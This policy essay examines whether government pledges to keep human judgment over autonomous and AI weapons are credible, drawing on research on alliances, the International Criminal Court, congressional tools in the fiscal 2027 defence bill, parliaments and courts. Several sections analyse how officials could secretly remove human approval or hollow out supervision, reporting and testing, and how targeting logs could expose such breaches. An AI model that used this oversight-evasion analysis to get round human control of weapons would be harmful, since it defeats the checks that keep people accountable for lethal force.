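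Changes of leader seem to disrupt democracies' alliances less. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that new leaders who drew their support from different social groups than their predecessors made nondemocracies more likely to abandon an alliance, but not democracies. This supports Gaubatz's view that orderly succession makes up for short tenures, at least for formal treaties with allies.

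Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). They reasoned that organised interests influence policy more than ordinary voters do, because keeping track of policy takes time and effort, and that each change of government brings in leaders who want to reward different groups. Democracies might therefore be bad at keeping informal commitments, and sign formal alliances to make their commitments more believable. In their data on whether allies intervened in wars, democracies were less reliable than other states.

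The two camps measured different things, so it would be rash to say which is right. A state can stay out of an ally's war without violating its treaty if the treaty did not cover that war, so a study of intervention may understate the reliability of states with narrow treaties. But if formal commitments make democracies reliable, as Gartzke and Gleditsch argued, the record of democratic alliances is weak evidence about informal pledges to keep human judgment.

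Democracies may also be better at keeping promises because they are careful about what they promise. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, studied alliance treaties from 1815 to 2003 and found that democracies allied with one another were more likely to promise only to consult in a future crisis. They suggest this is because democratic leaders expect to suffer for breaking their word, so they design agreements they can probably keep.

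Circumstances can also make promises easier to keep. Nieman and Gibler argued that democracies only appear to be better allies because they tend to be in peaceful surroundings, where nobody calls on them to fight. Peace may also have helped them become democracies, since a country without threatening neighbours has less need for a large army or a powerful ruler. The objection has less force against Leeds's study, which looked at how allies behaved in wartime, but keeping a promise to an ally is much harder in some wars than in others.

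A good record can be misleading because a government can keep more of its promises by making easier ones. Suppose that every government keeps 90% of its easy promises and 50% of its hard ones. A democracy will keep 82% of its promises overall if four-fifths of them are easy, while an autocracy will keep 58% if only one-fifth are. Despite the democracy's better record, both governments are equally likely to keep a given hard promise.

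A pledge to keep human judgment may be easy to honor at first but get harder as AI improves, so years of early compliance would be little evidence of what a government will do later. If democratic leaders are as careful as Chiba and colleagues think, they should foresee this and choose weaker wording from the start, which would explain why Bessent's description repeated the word "major".

### Promises of restraint in war

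Alliances are promises to fight, so the most useful evidence on promises not to use certain methods comes instead from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which can imprison people for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Governments that join allow an independent prosecutor to investigate their leaders, and they cannot exempt themselves from parts of the treaty. They can withdraw with a year's notice, but must still cooperate with cases that arose while they were members.

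Simmons and Danner (2010), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, proposed that some governments join the court to make their promises more believable. A government emerging from a civil war may want to convince rebels that it will stop committing atrocities, but the rebels have good reason to expect more because atrocities can bring military gains. Exposing its own leaders to prosecution makes the government's promise more convincing. A government with strong courts, a free press and competitive elections has less need to join because people at home can already hold its officials to account.

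Simmons and Danner tested this by comparing how quickly 189 countries ratified the treaty between 1998 and 2007. Their baseline was a nondemocracy that had not had a civil war between 1990 and 1997. Compared with that baseline:

- democracies without a recent civil war ratified at more than 12 times the rate
- nondemocracies with a recent civil war ratified at nearly 3 times the rate
- democracies with a recent civil war ratified at little more than a third of the rate.

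The pattern held after controlling for the size of the armed forces, earlier human rights treaties, foreign aid and many other factors. Ratification by the least credible governments was also associated with tentative moves towards peace, though these governments may have ratified because they were already tired of fighting.

Simmons and Danner conclude that peaceful democracies joined the International Criminal Court readily because they did not expect their own citizens to be prosecuted. In their account, democracies with recent civil wars, such as India, were reluctant to join because they could already hold officials to account and saw little point in giving up sovereignty. A less flattering explanation is that these democracies had the most to fear from a prosecutor. That does not explain why nondemocracies with similar wars were much quicker to join, unless their rulers were confident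 that they could obstruct the court by withholding evidence or refusing to hand over suspects. The governments' public statements do not settle the question, since most offered only generalities about justice and peace.

Democracies joined the court quickly when membership was unlikely to restrict them in war and slowly when it might have. If the same holds for AI, a democracy with no prospect of a major war would sign almost any pledge to preserve human judgment, and a rival would learn very little from its signature. The United States, Russia, China and India, whose promises matter most here, all opposed the court and stayed out of it.

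The ICC's example also suggests that an autocracy can make up for weak institutions at home by accepting outside enforcement. If China let foreign inspectors examine the human-approval controls on its weapons, a rival might trust its pledge more than an American pledge backed only by Congress and the press. A democracy that considers its institutions good enough may see no reason to make the same offer, even though foreigners cannot vote in its elections or subpoena its officials.

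### What rivals believe about democracies

Democratic institutions cannot make a pledge credible unless foreigners believe those institutions will hold leaders to it. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo gave 2,009 Americans descriptions of countries in international disputes, randomly varying features such as the type of government, and asked which countries would stand firm. Participants judged democracies 4.2 percentage points less likely to do so than dictatorships, although the theory of audience costs predicts the opposite. Members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, gave similar answers.

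Renshon, Yarhi-Milo and Kertzer later tested beliefs about democracies more broadly in *Democratic Reputations in Crises and War*, using experiments with Knesset members and six national samples in four democracies. Participants viewed democracies considerably more favourably in wars than in the crises that precede them. The researchers concluded that democracies may have more trouble showing resolve than the theories suggest.

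Resolve, though, is willingness to fight or stand firm, while a pledge of human judgment requires willingness to hold back. An opponent who doubts a democracy's resolve could therefore find such a pledge either more or less believable. The opponent might expect a democracy that avoids risk to keep cautious officers in charge of its weapons, or might expect a government so afraid of casualties to hand the fighting over to machines as soon as its own soldiers start dying. Neither study covered promises of restraint or AI.

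The participants also all lived in democracies, while the people who need convincing are in Beijing and Moscow. Snyder and Borghard studied real crises and found that authoritarian governments threatened by democracies did not see audience costs in the way the theory requires. A ruler who has spent a career in a system where the leader controls the press may not believe that the press can constrain an American president.

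In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and the country then destroyed its stockpile. Ken Alibek later became second in command of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat and then defected. He wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet side did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had hidden their program better. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and secretly expanded its own work on them.

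Alibek joined the Soviet program only in the mid-1970s, so he was reporting what colleagues believed rather than how the leadership made its decision. Officials who wanted a larger program also had an obvious motive to insist that the Americans were cheating. But if mistrust played a part, the American press and Congress did not dispel it, even though the United States had openly destroyed a stockpile. A government that keeps officers in charge of its AI systems has nothing comparable to destroy in public.

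Russian leaders have also complained that Western promises do not outlast the people who made them. At the Munich Security Conference in 2007, President Vladimir Putin asked what had happened to the assurances Western countries gave after the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, was dissolved. He meant assurances that NATO, the Western alliance, would not expand eastwards. Western officials and many historians deny that Western governments ever made a binding promise not to expand. The argument has lasted for decades because the statements in question were made in meetings and never written into a treaty. The Shenzhen understanding could easily cause a similar dispute, with each side remembering the discussion differently.

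Putin's complaint may have been partly tactical, and a government can pretend to distrust a promise to justify its own weapons. This makes it hard to judge rivals' beliefs from their public statements. Their military preparations are more informative. If China slowed its work on autonomous command after an American pledge, that would be better evidence of trust than any official statement.

### Audiences in autocracies

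Foreigners who put little trust in democratic institutions might trust autocratic ones even less. Susan Hyde and Elizabeth Saunders reviewed research on both kinds of government in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* (2020) and concluded that autocrats sometimes face as much pressure at home as democratic leaders do. But the usual level of constraint is higher in a democracy, and leaders of either kind can raise or lower it to some extent. For example, an autocrat can raise it by making a public vow in front of the generals who could remove him, while a democratic leader can lower it by keeping a decision within a small circle of officials.

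Hyde and Saunders's account helps explain why the studies of threats found so little difference. An autocrat who wants a threat to be believed can deliberately put his reputation at stake, which makes his position more like a democratic leader's while the crisis lasts. For a pledge of human judgment, the difference between them would matter most after the public has stopped paying attention. The autocrat can then escape scrutiny again almost immediately, while a democratic leader who wants to escape some of it has to get around institutions that keep operating between crises.

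China is hard to place in Weeks's categories. The Communist Party governs, which suggests a single-party regime, but Weeks's distinction depends on whether the party can restrain its leader. Xi has removed the limit on presidential terms, purged senior generals and put allies in high office. The more he controls appointments and the security services, the more China resembles a personalist regime, the type whose threats met much more resistance. Weeks's data stop in 1999, long before Xi took power. Weeks also listed the credibility of treaty promises among the questions for future research.

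Ordinary citizens can matter in China as well. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe asked Chinese citizens to judge their government's handling of territorial disputes. Participants disapproved more of inaction if the government had first made an explicit threat to use force, much as Americans did in Tomz's study. But they approved of vague threats that the government didn't carry out, so it could gain from tough rhetoric without acting on it. Their approval also rose when the government justified restraint by pointing to future success.

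That last result suggests that Beijing could defend a costly policy of restraint to its own public. It could probably also defend abandoning the policy, by presenting faster weapons as necessary for national strength. The Chinese public's dislike of empty threats would do little to help Washington if the Chinese navy secretly let its missiles fire without an officer's approval, because state censors can keep the public from finding out.

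## What legislatures can do to bind a military to human judgment

Legislatures can help enforce a pledge without waiting for voters to punish a government that breaks it. In rough order from strongest to weakest, they can write the pledge into law, make military funding depend on it, set the procedure for approving new weapons, demand reports when practice changes, or question officials in public. Each tool changes what a government has to do to break the pledge in secret or abandon it openly.

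### Five tools

If a law forbids weapons to fire without an officer's consent, a secret breach is illegal. The officers, engineers and lawyers told to carry it out would know the order was unlawful, which gives each of them a reason to refuse or complain. A law is also harder to reverse openly than a pledge. In the United States, a president can drop a pledge by announcing it, but repealing a law normally takes a majority in the House of Representatives, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature.

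Congress has gone part of the way toward requiring human judgment in the use of nuclear weapons. The defence act it passed in December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires deliberate human action. This is weaker than a ban because it doesn't prohibit any specific action. But a president who wanted machines to launch nuclear missiles would have to contradict an act of Congress, not just rescind the memorandum Biden issued two months earlier.

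Congress can also refuse to provide funding. The US Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has appropriated, so officials who secretly broke a funding ban would have to disguise the spending, and an accountant or contractor might notice. Funding bans can defeat a determined president. Since 2011, Congress has barred the use of military funds to move detainees from Guantánamo Bay to the United States, and Barack Obama left office without closing the prison. The Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would extend the ban again. The need for regular extensions is a weakness, because Congress may not need a vote to reverse the ban openly if it can simply let it lapse.

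The draft also offers a stricter model in its limits on US troop cuts in Europe. The Pentagon could not spend money on the cuts until 90 days after the defense secretary and the US commander in Europe had each independently sent Congress a certification and an assessment. A similar rule could bar spending on any system that removes human approval until 90 days after the secretary and the commander who would use it had both certified it. A secret breach would then require two officials to deceive Congress, and a rival would get at least 90 days' warning of an open reversal.

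Funding conditions work better on fleets than on software. Building autonomous ships takes billions of dollars, but switching off the human approval step on an existing ship costs almost nothing, so Congress has no budget line it could cut to prevent that.

A codified review process might catch that change if it covered software updates. The senior-level review in Directive 3000.09 is only the department's own rule, and the deputy defense secretary can waive it for urgent military need. If a statute required the review, only Congress could abolish it. Officials could still break the pledge in secret by hiding a weapon from the reviewers or by treating the review as a formality. It would be hard to prove that a review had been a formality, but there would be a signed record of it.

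Congress has used reporting duties more than any other tool on autonomous weapons. The defence act of December 2023 requires the secretary of defence to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The act of December 2024 requires an annual report, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver. Officials could keep a breach secret only by leaving it out of the report, and knowingly filing a false report that the law requires is a federal crime.

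Neither duty prevents an open reversal. The notice about the directive may arrive 30 days after the change, when the battle that prompted the change may already be over. A unit could also reduce its supervision of an approved weapon without anyone changing the directive or approving a new weapon. Officials might then conclude that they had nothing to report.

Presidents sometimes ignore these duties. In 2014, the Obama administration exchanged five Guantánamo detainees for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon had broken the law and spent money that Congress had not made available for the transfer, but nobody faced prosecution. The administration argued that waiting would have endangered Bergdahl's life, and a president could make a similar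 argument for removing human approval in the middle of a naval battle.

Congress has milder ways to get its reports. One section of the Senate draft would restrict the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress receives a briefing on a laboratory project. Such a restriction can embarrass an official who is slow to answer, but it would hardly deter one who thought a secret program might win a war.

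Hearings are the weakest tool because they change no rules. An official can keep a breach secret by lying, or by persuading the committee to hear the answer in closed session, where secrecy rules limit what members can do with it. An official who openly reverses a commitment faces only unpleasant questions. Hearings also need a willing committee chair, and in Congress the chair comes from the majority party, which is often the president's own. They can still be useful after the fact, as when senators investigated the secret bombing of Cambodia years after it began.

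### The Senate's draft rules

Until 2026, Congress had mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons. Its first serious attempt to regulate them is in the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets military policy and authorises spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9 in June, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

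The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that it also tries to spell out what the phrase involves. Autonomous weapons and related AI systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and supply the data that supervision requires
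- include a means of intervention or termination, and fail-safes that allow manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind their selection of targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

The department would also have to keep a repository of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would write the directive's review process into law and set standards for testing. It would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would forbid their use for other lethal force only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported.

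Targeting records would probably do the most to expose a secret breach. If a missile system waited only five seconds for an officer's answer before firing, its log could show forty launches in a battle but only three answers. An investigator with the log could discover this without persuading a sailor to talk or guessing what the software had done. Without the records, the government could insist that an officer had been "involved", and nobody could prove otherwise.

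Most of the committee's rules follow the Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act, which the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. The Republican majority accepted the language into the base text of the defence bill. The Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) shows that the sponsors were reacting to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist AI companies that had insisted on safeguards. Senators therefore acted on a dispute that was already public, and a secret change to a weapon would not have prompted them in the same way.

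The committee also took up much of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force as the military uses more AI, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Other Democrats introduced competing proposals within days. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) dealt with the design and safety of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

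The draft leaves out some of the stricter proposals. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee's ban covers only the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. An AI system could therefore still choose the targets, as long as a human decided to fire. The Arms Control Association also found the draft less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

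More importantly for a rival, none of the listed safeguards requires a person to approve an attack in advance. Human supervision and the ability to stop the system are enough. The Coons–Reed text (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2026) describes human intervention as a way to deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". A fleet that attacks the ships it was meant to attack shows neither, so its operators could watch the whole battle without making any decisions.

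The draft also plans for much more autonomy. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, responsible for doctrine, joint training and operational use. Another section covers using AI agents "at scale and speed". These goals are compatible with the safeguards, since a military can buy thousands of autonomous weapons and still supervise them. But the draft pushes the military towards larger numbers, and as the number of weapons per supervisor grows, supervision can easily become nominal approval.

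### What has survived

The draft rules have passed only a committee. On 14 July, the Senate voted 50–46 to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Democrats had written most of the bill's AI safeguards, but ABC News' *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026) reported that they blocked it because they opposed the war, which was unrelated to the safeguards.

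Eight days later, the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines. According to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026), Republican leaders planned to merge it later with a disputed measure on voter eligibility. That gave senators another reason to fight over the bill. The House draft would update policies on autonomous weapons, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, complained in *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons* that it did not strengthen the requirements for human control.

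In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft because the full Senate had not yet passed a bill. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still calling on Congress to include safeguards. On 12 November, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported another dispute over the bill's contents. The Senate's safeguards were still only a proposal when Trump met Xi a week later.

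The two chambers could agree on a compromise defence bill quickly. Last year, the House passed one on 10 December and the Senate followed on 17 December by 77 votes to 20, according to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025). Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than six decades, so members can reasonably expect another. But negotiators from the two chambers usually settle the text in private, and members then vote on the whole package. A negotiator could give up the provision on targeting records in exchange for a shipyard contract, and few members would vote against a trillion-dollar defence bill to restore it.

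### How the military could get round the rules

Even if all the safeguards survive, the Pentagon will decide much of what they mean. The Coons–Reed bill requires the secretary to classify each system by the "appropriate level of human judgment" needed to reduce risks to American personnel and civilians. Those aims are sensible, but they don't address a rival's concerns. A missile aimed at a Chinese destroyer in open ocean may threaten no civilians and no Americans, so the secretary could reasonably decide that it needs very little human judgment. The Chinese navy would see that missile as exactly the kind of weapon the pledge seemed to rule out.

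Congress has left such matters to the Pentagon before. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act requires an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior Pentagon officials work out policy on the governance and risks of advanced AI, according to LawAI, a research institute. Legislators have reason to delegate, since they do not know what weapons will look like in five years. But if the officials who want a weapon also decide how much human judgment its use requires, they can loosen the rule without asking Congress.

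Another gap would open as AI improves, because the bill requires a manual override only until AI systems are about as reliable as crewed ones (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, *RAIDA One Pager*, 2026). This makes sense for preventing accidents, since a less reliable person should not overrule a more reliable machine. But it makes the commitment less reassuring to a rival, because the safeguard ends just when the military has the most to gain from breaking its promise.

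Legislators also tend to include exceptions for emergencies. The Senate draft would require 120 days' notice before the Pentagon reduces American forces in a NATO country, unless the president identifies an immediate need to use force and reports to Congress under the war powers law. A similar exception to a rule requiring human approval would keep the rule in force in peacetime, when few commanders want to break it, and lift it as soon as fighting starts. But without an exception, a president who believes that following the rule will lose a battle may defy it.

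The department can also weaken a check, without any change in the law, by cutting the staff and funding needed to carry it out. The Senate draft relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that independently tests weapons, to make sure that autonomous systems work against an enemy that adapts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in 2025, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. An overworked tester may have to accept the manufacturer's own data on whether an operator can stop the weapon in time.

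The greatest weakness may be political, because legislators from both parties want the United States to stay ahead of China. When Democrats blocked the defence bill, the Republican chairman complained in *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement on the NDAA* (Office of Sen. Roger Wicker, 2026) that they had also held up bipartisan measures on chips and AI aimed at China. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among "increasingly aligned adversaries" and recommends extra money for drones. The Democrats' own AI bill calls military adoption of AI an "urgent strategic imperative".

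None of these politicians has publicly supported removing humans from the decision to kill. Most of them still expect the United States to have both human judgment and faster weapons than China, so they have not had to choose between the two. If commanders testified that they were losing simulated wars because of the human approval requirement, many legislators would probably want to relax it and would have no motive to expose a military that violated it.

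Public opinion offers only limited protection. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75% of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI. But the question contrasted a moderate position with an extreme one and did not mention any drawbacks of requiring human judgment, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters would object if a warship fired without permission to save its crew.

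Personal and institutional pride may do more. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. A senator who doesn't care much about autonomous weapons may still be furious to learn that officials ignored a law the senator wrote.

### Consent in parliamentary systems

In a parliamentary system, the government normally has a majority in the legislature, so a law binds it only as long as its supporters there want it to. Germany has nevertheless given its parliament, the Bundestag, unusual control over the armed forces. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the Bundestag's consent to send troops into armed operations. Under a 2005 law, the government's request must state the mission, the area, the maximum number of troops, their capabilities, the cost and the duration. The Bundestag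 can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and it can withdraw its consent.

The Bundestag's mandates for military deployments usually last no more than a year. If a mandate stated that an officer would approve every strike, the government would have to defend or drop that promise at each renewal. Reversing it openly would require a vote, and breaking it secretly would mean misleading the parliament that had authorised the mission. But the government decides what the request says, and in an emergency it can send troops first and seek approval afterwards. The Bundestag has also traditionally voted on where soldiers go and what their mission is, not on how their software selects targets.

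Control over procurement may matter more. The Bundestag's budget committee must approve defence contracts worth more than €25 million. German politicians argued for years about whether to arm the military's Heron TP drones, and in December 2020 the Social Democrats, who were part of the governing coalition, refused to agree. An American president's party can put up similar resistance, but a German coalition partner can also bring down the government. Parliament approved the weapons in April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Parliamentary control had delayed the arming of the drones until legislators' view of the threat changed.

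Germany also makes it easier than the United States does for a legislative minority to investigate. A quarter of the members of the Bundestag's defence committee can force the committee to open an inquiry, whereas the majority party usually controls investigations in Congress. A German government can therefore win every vote on a weapon and still face an inquiry into it. Members could start one without the approval of the politicians they suspect, although they would first need something to suspect.

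Britain has weaker rules. The prime minister can legally send forces to war without a vote, although governments have often sought one since the invasion of Iraq in 2003. David Cameron dropped plans to strike Syria in 2013 after losing a vote 285 to 272. Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria in 2018 without a vote, and Rishi Sunak did the same in Yemen in 2024. A British government with a secure majority could also repeal a law on human judgment within weeks, without needing the support of a separate president or 60 senators.

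The American system makes safeguards harder to remove but also harder to create, as the unrelated fight over Iran has shown. A rival should therefore trust an American statute more than a British one with the same wording, but the United States has not yet passed such a statute.

### What a vague law would still do

The best argument for the Senate's draft is that it creates a written record. Even if "appropriate" has no clear meaning and the secretary can approve almost anything, somebody has to write down what level of judgment each weapon needs, who approved it and how it chose its targets. Those records can become public later, when another party controls a committee or a new secretary wants to blame the old one. Officials who know this may refuse to sign something they could not defend.

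The earlier model gives a rough estimate of how much better records could help. For a democracy with a tightly held program, a 2% exposure rate deterred breaches worth up to 7.4 to the leader. If better records doubled the rate to 4%, that limit would rise to 13.8. The penalty might also grow, because a leader is in more trouble for breaking a law than for loosely interpreting a phrase from a television interview. But this deters a leader only if the records show what really happened and reach someone outside the program, so a log that the navy sealed for fifty years would hardly affect the exposure rate.

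A law also has to be repealed in public, because somebody has to introduce a bill and members have to vote on it. American voters might still miss a repeal, since it can take one line and last year's defence act ran to almost 3,100 pages. China's embassy has the staff to read the whole act, so China would probably find out even if the American public did not.

This advantage disappears if the government can get what it wants by reinterpreting the law, because it would not need a bill. Where the wording is firm, as in the ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, repeal would give a rival warning. The committee published its current draft in June and Congress was still arguing over it in mid-November, so a repeal in the same kind of bill might give China five months' notice. That is much better than learning about a new software setting in battle, but not enough time to build an autonomous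 fleet.

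## Whether courts would enforce a pledge

Courts could in principle enforce a pledge more directly than voters or legislators can, because a judge can order officials to stop. But an American judge could stop the navy from letting an AI system decide whether to fire only if four conditions were met: a binding rule prohibits the change, the claimant has the right to sue, courts are willing to decide the question, and the government has to disclose the evidence. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6%.

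### A binding rule

The existing pledges are public statements and internal policies, which outsiders generally cannot enforce in court. The nuclear principle that Congress endorsed in 2024 is a statement of policy, which courts rarely treat as legally binding.

American courts might not enforce even a treaty. In 2004, the International Court of Justice told the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans because the authorities had not informed them of their right to contact their consulate. The United States had promised by treaty to comply with the court's decisions, and President George W. Bush told state courts to do so. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that neither the international court's decision nor the president's order bound Texas, because Congress had never turned the treaty promise into domestic law. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51,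 that August. A treaty on human judgment could likewise bind the United States under international law without giving American judges the power to enforce it.

### A claimant

To sue in federal court, a claimant must show a concrete injury that the defendant has caused or is about to cause. This requirement, called standing, is hard to meet when the government's conduct is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They often spoke to people whom the government was likely to be monitoring, but the list of targets was secret. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing because they could only speculate that the government had intercepted their conversations.

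A leak can solve this problem. Later in 2013, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, disclosed an order requiring a phone company to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it had standing, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised this collection. A lawsuit over a secret change to missile software would probably need a leak too.

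A lawsuit would also need a plaintiff whom the change had injured. An officer might not qualify. In 2016 a judge dismissed a suit by Nathan Smith, an army captain who argued that he was serving in a war Congress had not approved. Members of Congress who sued over the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 also lacked standing. Chinese sailors hit by the missiles would have been injured, but their families would face the next obstacle.

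### A question that judges will answer

American courts refuse to decide "political questions", which they think the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. In 2010, after news reports that the government planned to kill Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American cleric in Yemen with ties to al-Qaeda, his father asked a court to forbid it unless his son posed an imminent threat. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, ruling that the father lacked standing and that the decision to kill was a political question. Bates called the second conclusion "somewhat unsettling". An American drone killed al-Aulaqi in September 2011.

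In *bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), relatives of two men killed in a 2012 drone strike in Yemen sought a declaration that the strike was unlawful. An appeals court refused to consider the claim because judges would have had to second-guess the military's choice of target. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the decision, added a separate opinion complaining that congressional oversight was "a joke".

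A precise statute might help a claimant overcome this obstacle. Judges can decide whether a missile was fired without an officer's recorded consent, and the Supreme Court held in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) that a dispute over a statute does not become a political question just because it involves foreign policy. But if the law required only "appropriate" human judgment, as the Senate's draft does, a court would have to decide how much judgment a sea battle allows, and judges would probably leave that question to naval commanders.

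### Evidence

The government can also withhold the evidence. In 1948, a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report, but the Air Force said that releasing it would endanger national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted this claim without requiring any judge to read the report, and the widows later settled.

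In 2000, a daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to make safety modifications, and revealed nothing important about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force could have feared revealing how the bomber itself worked. That is possible, but for 47 years nobody outside the government could read the report and argue the point. The code that controls when a missile fires is much more plausibly a military secret than an account of an engine fire, so even a sceptical judge would probably let the navy withhold it.

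Some claimants do clear all four hurdles. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court stopped the military commissions that Bush had set up to try prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, because they violated the statute on military justice and the Geneva Conventions. Salim Hamdan had standing because he was facing trial, and the rules of the commissions were public. Congress authorised new commissions less than four months later. The ruling had forced the government to change the law openly, and a rival could expect little more from a court that enforced a statute on human judgment.

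### Courts that ruled on military operations

Israel's High Court is more willing to hear such cases. It lets advocacy groups sue over government policy without showing that it has injured them, and it rejected the government's argument that the killing of suspected militants was no business of judges. In 2006, Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch, in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, held that international law neither always prohibits targeted killings nor always permits them. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israeli Supreme Court Approves Restricted Targeted Killings* describes four tasks that the state must perform. It must:

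- have reliable information about the target before it strikes
- arrest the person instead if that is feasible
- call off an attack that would do disproportionate harm to civilians
- have the strike independently investigated afterwards.

The court refused to ban the practice, but it required the military to examine each case individually and kept the power to review the findings. This ruling is the closest any of these courts has come to requiring human judgment, but it did not specify how long an examination should take or how much of it a machine could do. In 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* cited intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza marked by an AI system called Lavender. The army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence. Without the military's own records, a court could hardly determine whether such checks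 were more than nominal approval.

The family in *bin Ali Jaber* also sued in Germany, because the United States relays signals to its drones through Ramstein Air Base there. The ICRC's *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen* reproduces part of a 2019 judgment in which a court in Münster ruled for the family and noted that an American court had declined to examine the strike's legality. According to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use …* (2021), the Münster court ordered the German government to make sure that the United States used Ramstein for such strikes only in accordance with international law. A higher court overturned the order.

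The Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint in July 2025. According to heise online's *Ramstein landmark ruling*, the court recognised that Germany has a general duty to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of international humanitarian law, even abroad. But Germany is required to act only if there is a sufficient link to the German state and a serious risk of systematic violations. The lower courts had found no such risk, so the judges left open whether Germany was responsible for what happened through Ramstein, according to osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge*.

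ECCHR, which supported the family, complained in *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) that the court had failed to send a strong signal. Its lawyer, Andreas Schüller, was more hopeful, telling Table.Media's *'Ramstein proceedings'* (2025) that courts can review violations of international law despite the high hurdles. But the German test doesn't necessarily cover a pledge of human judgment. No treaty specifically requires an officer to approve each strike, so the United States could direct autonomous weapons through Ramstein and break its pledge without necessarily violating international law.

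Both cases were also slow. The Israeli judgment came almost five years after the petition, and the last German judgment came nearly 13 years after the strike.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known lawsuit over limits on military AI arose from Anthropic's terms, which barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how, in autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible.

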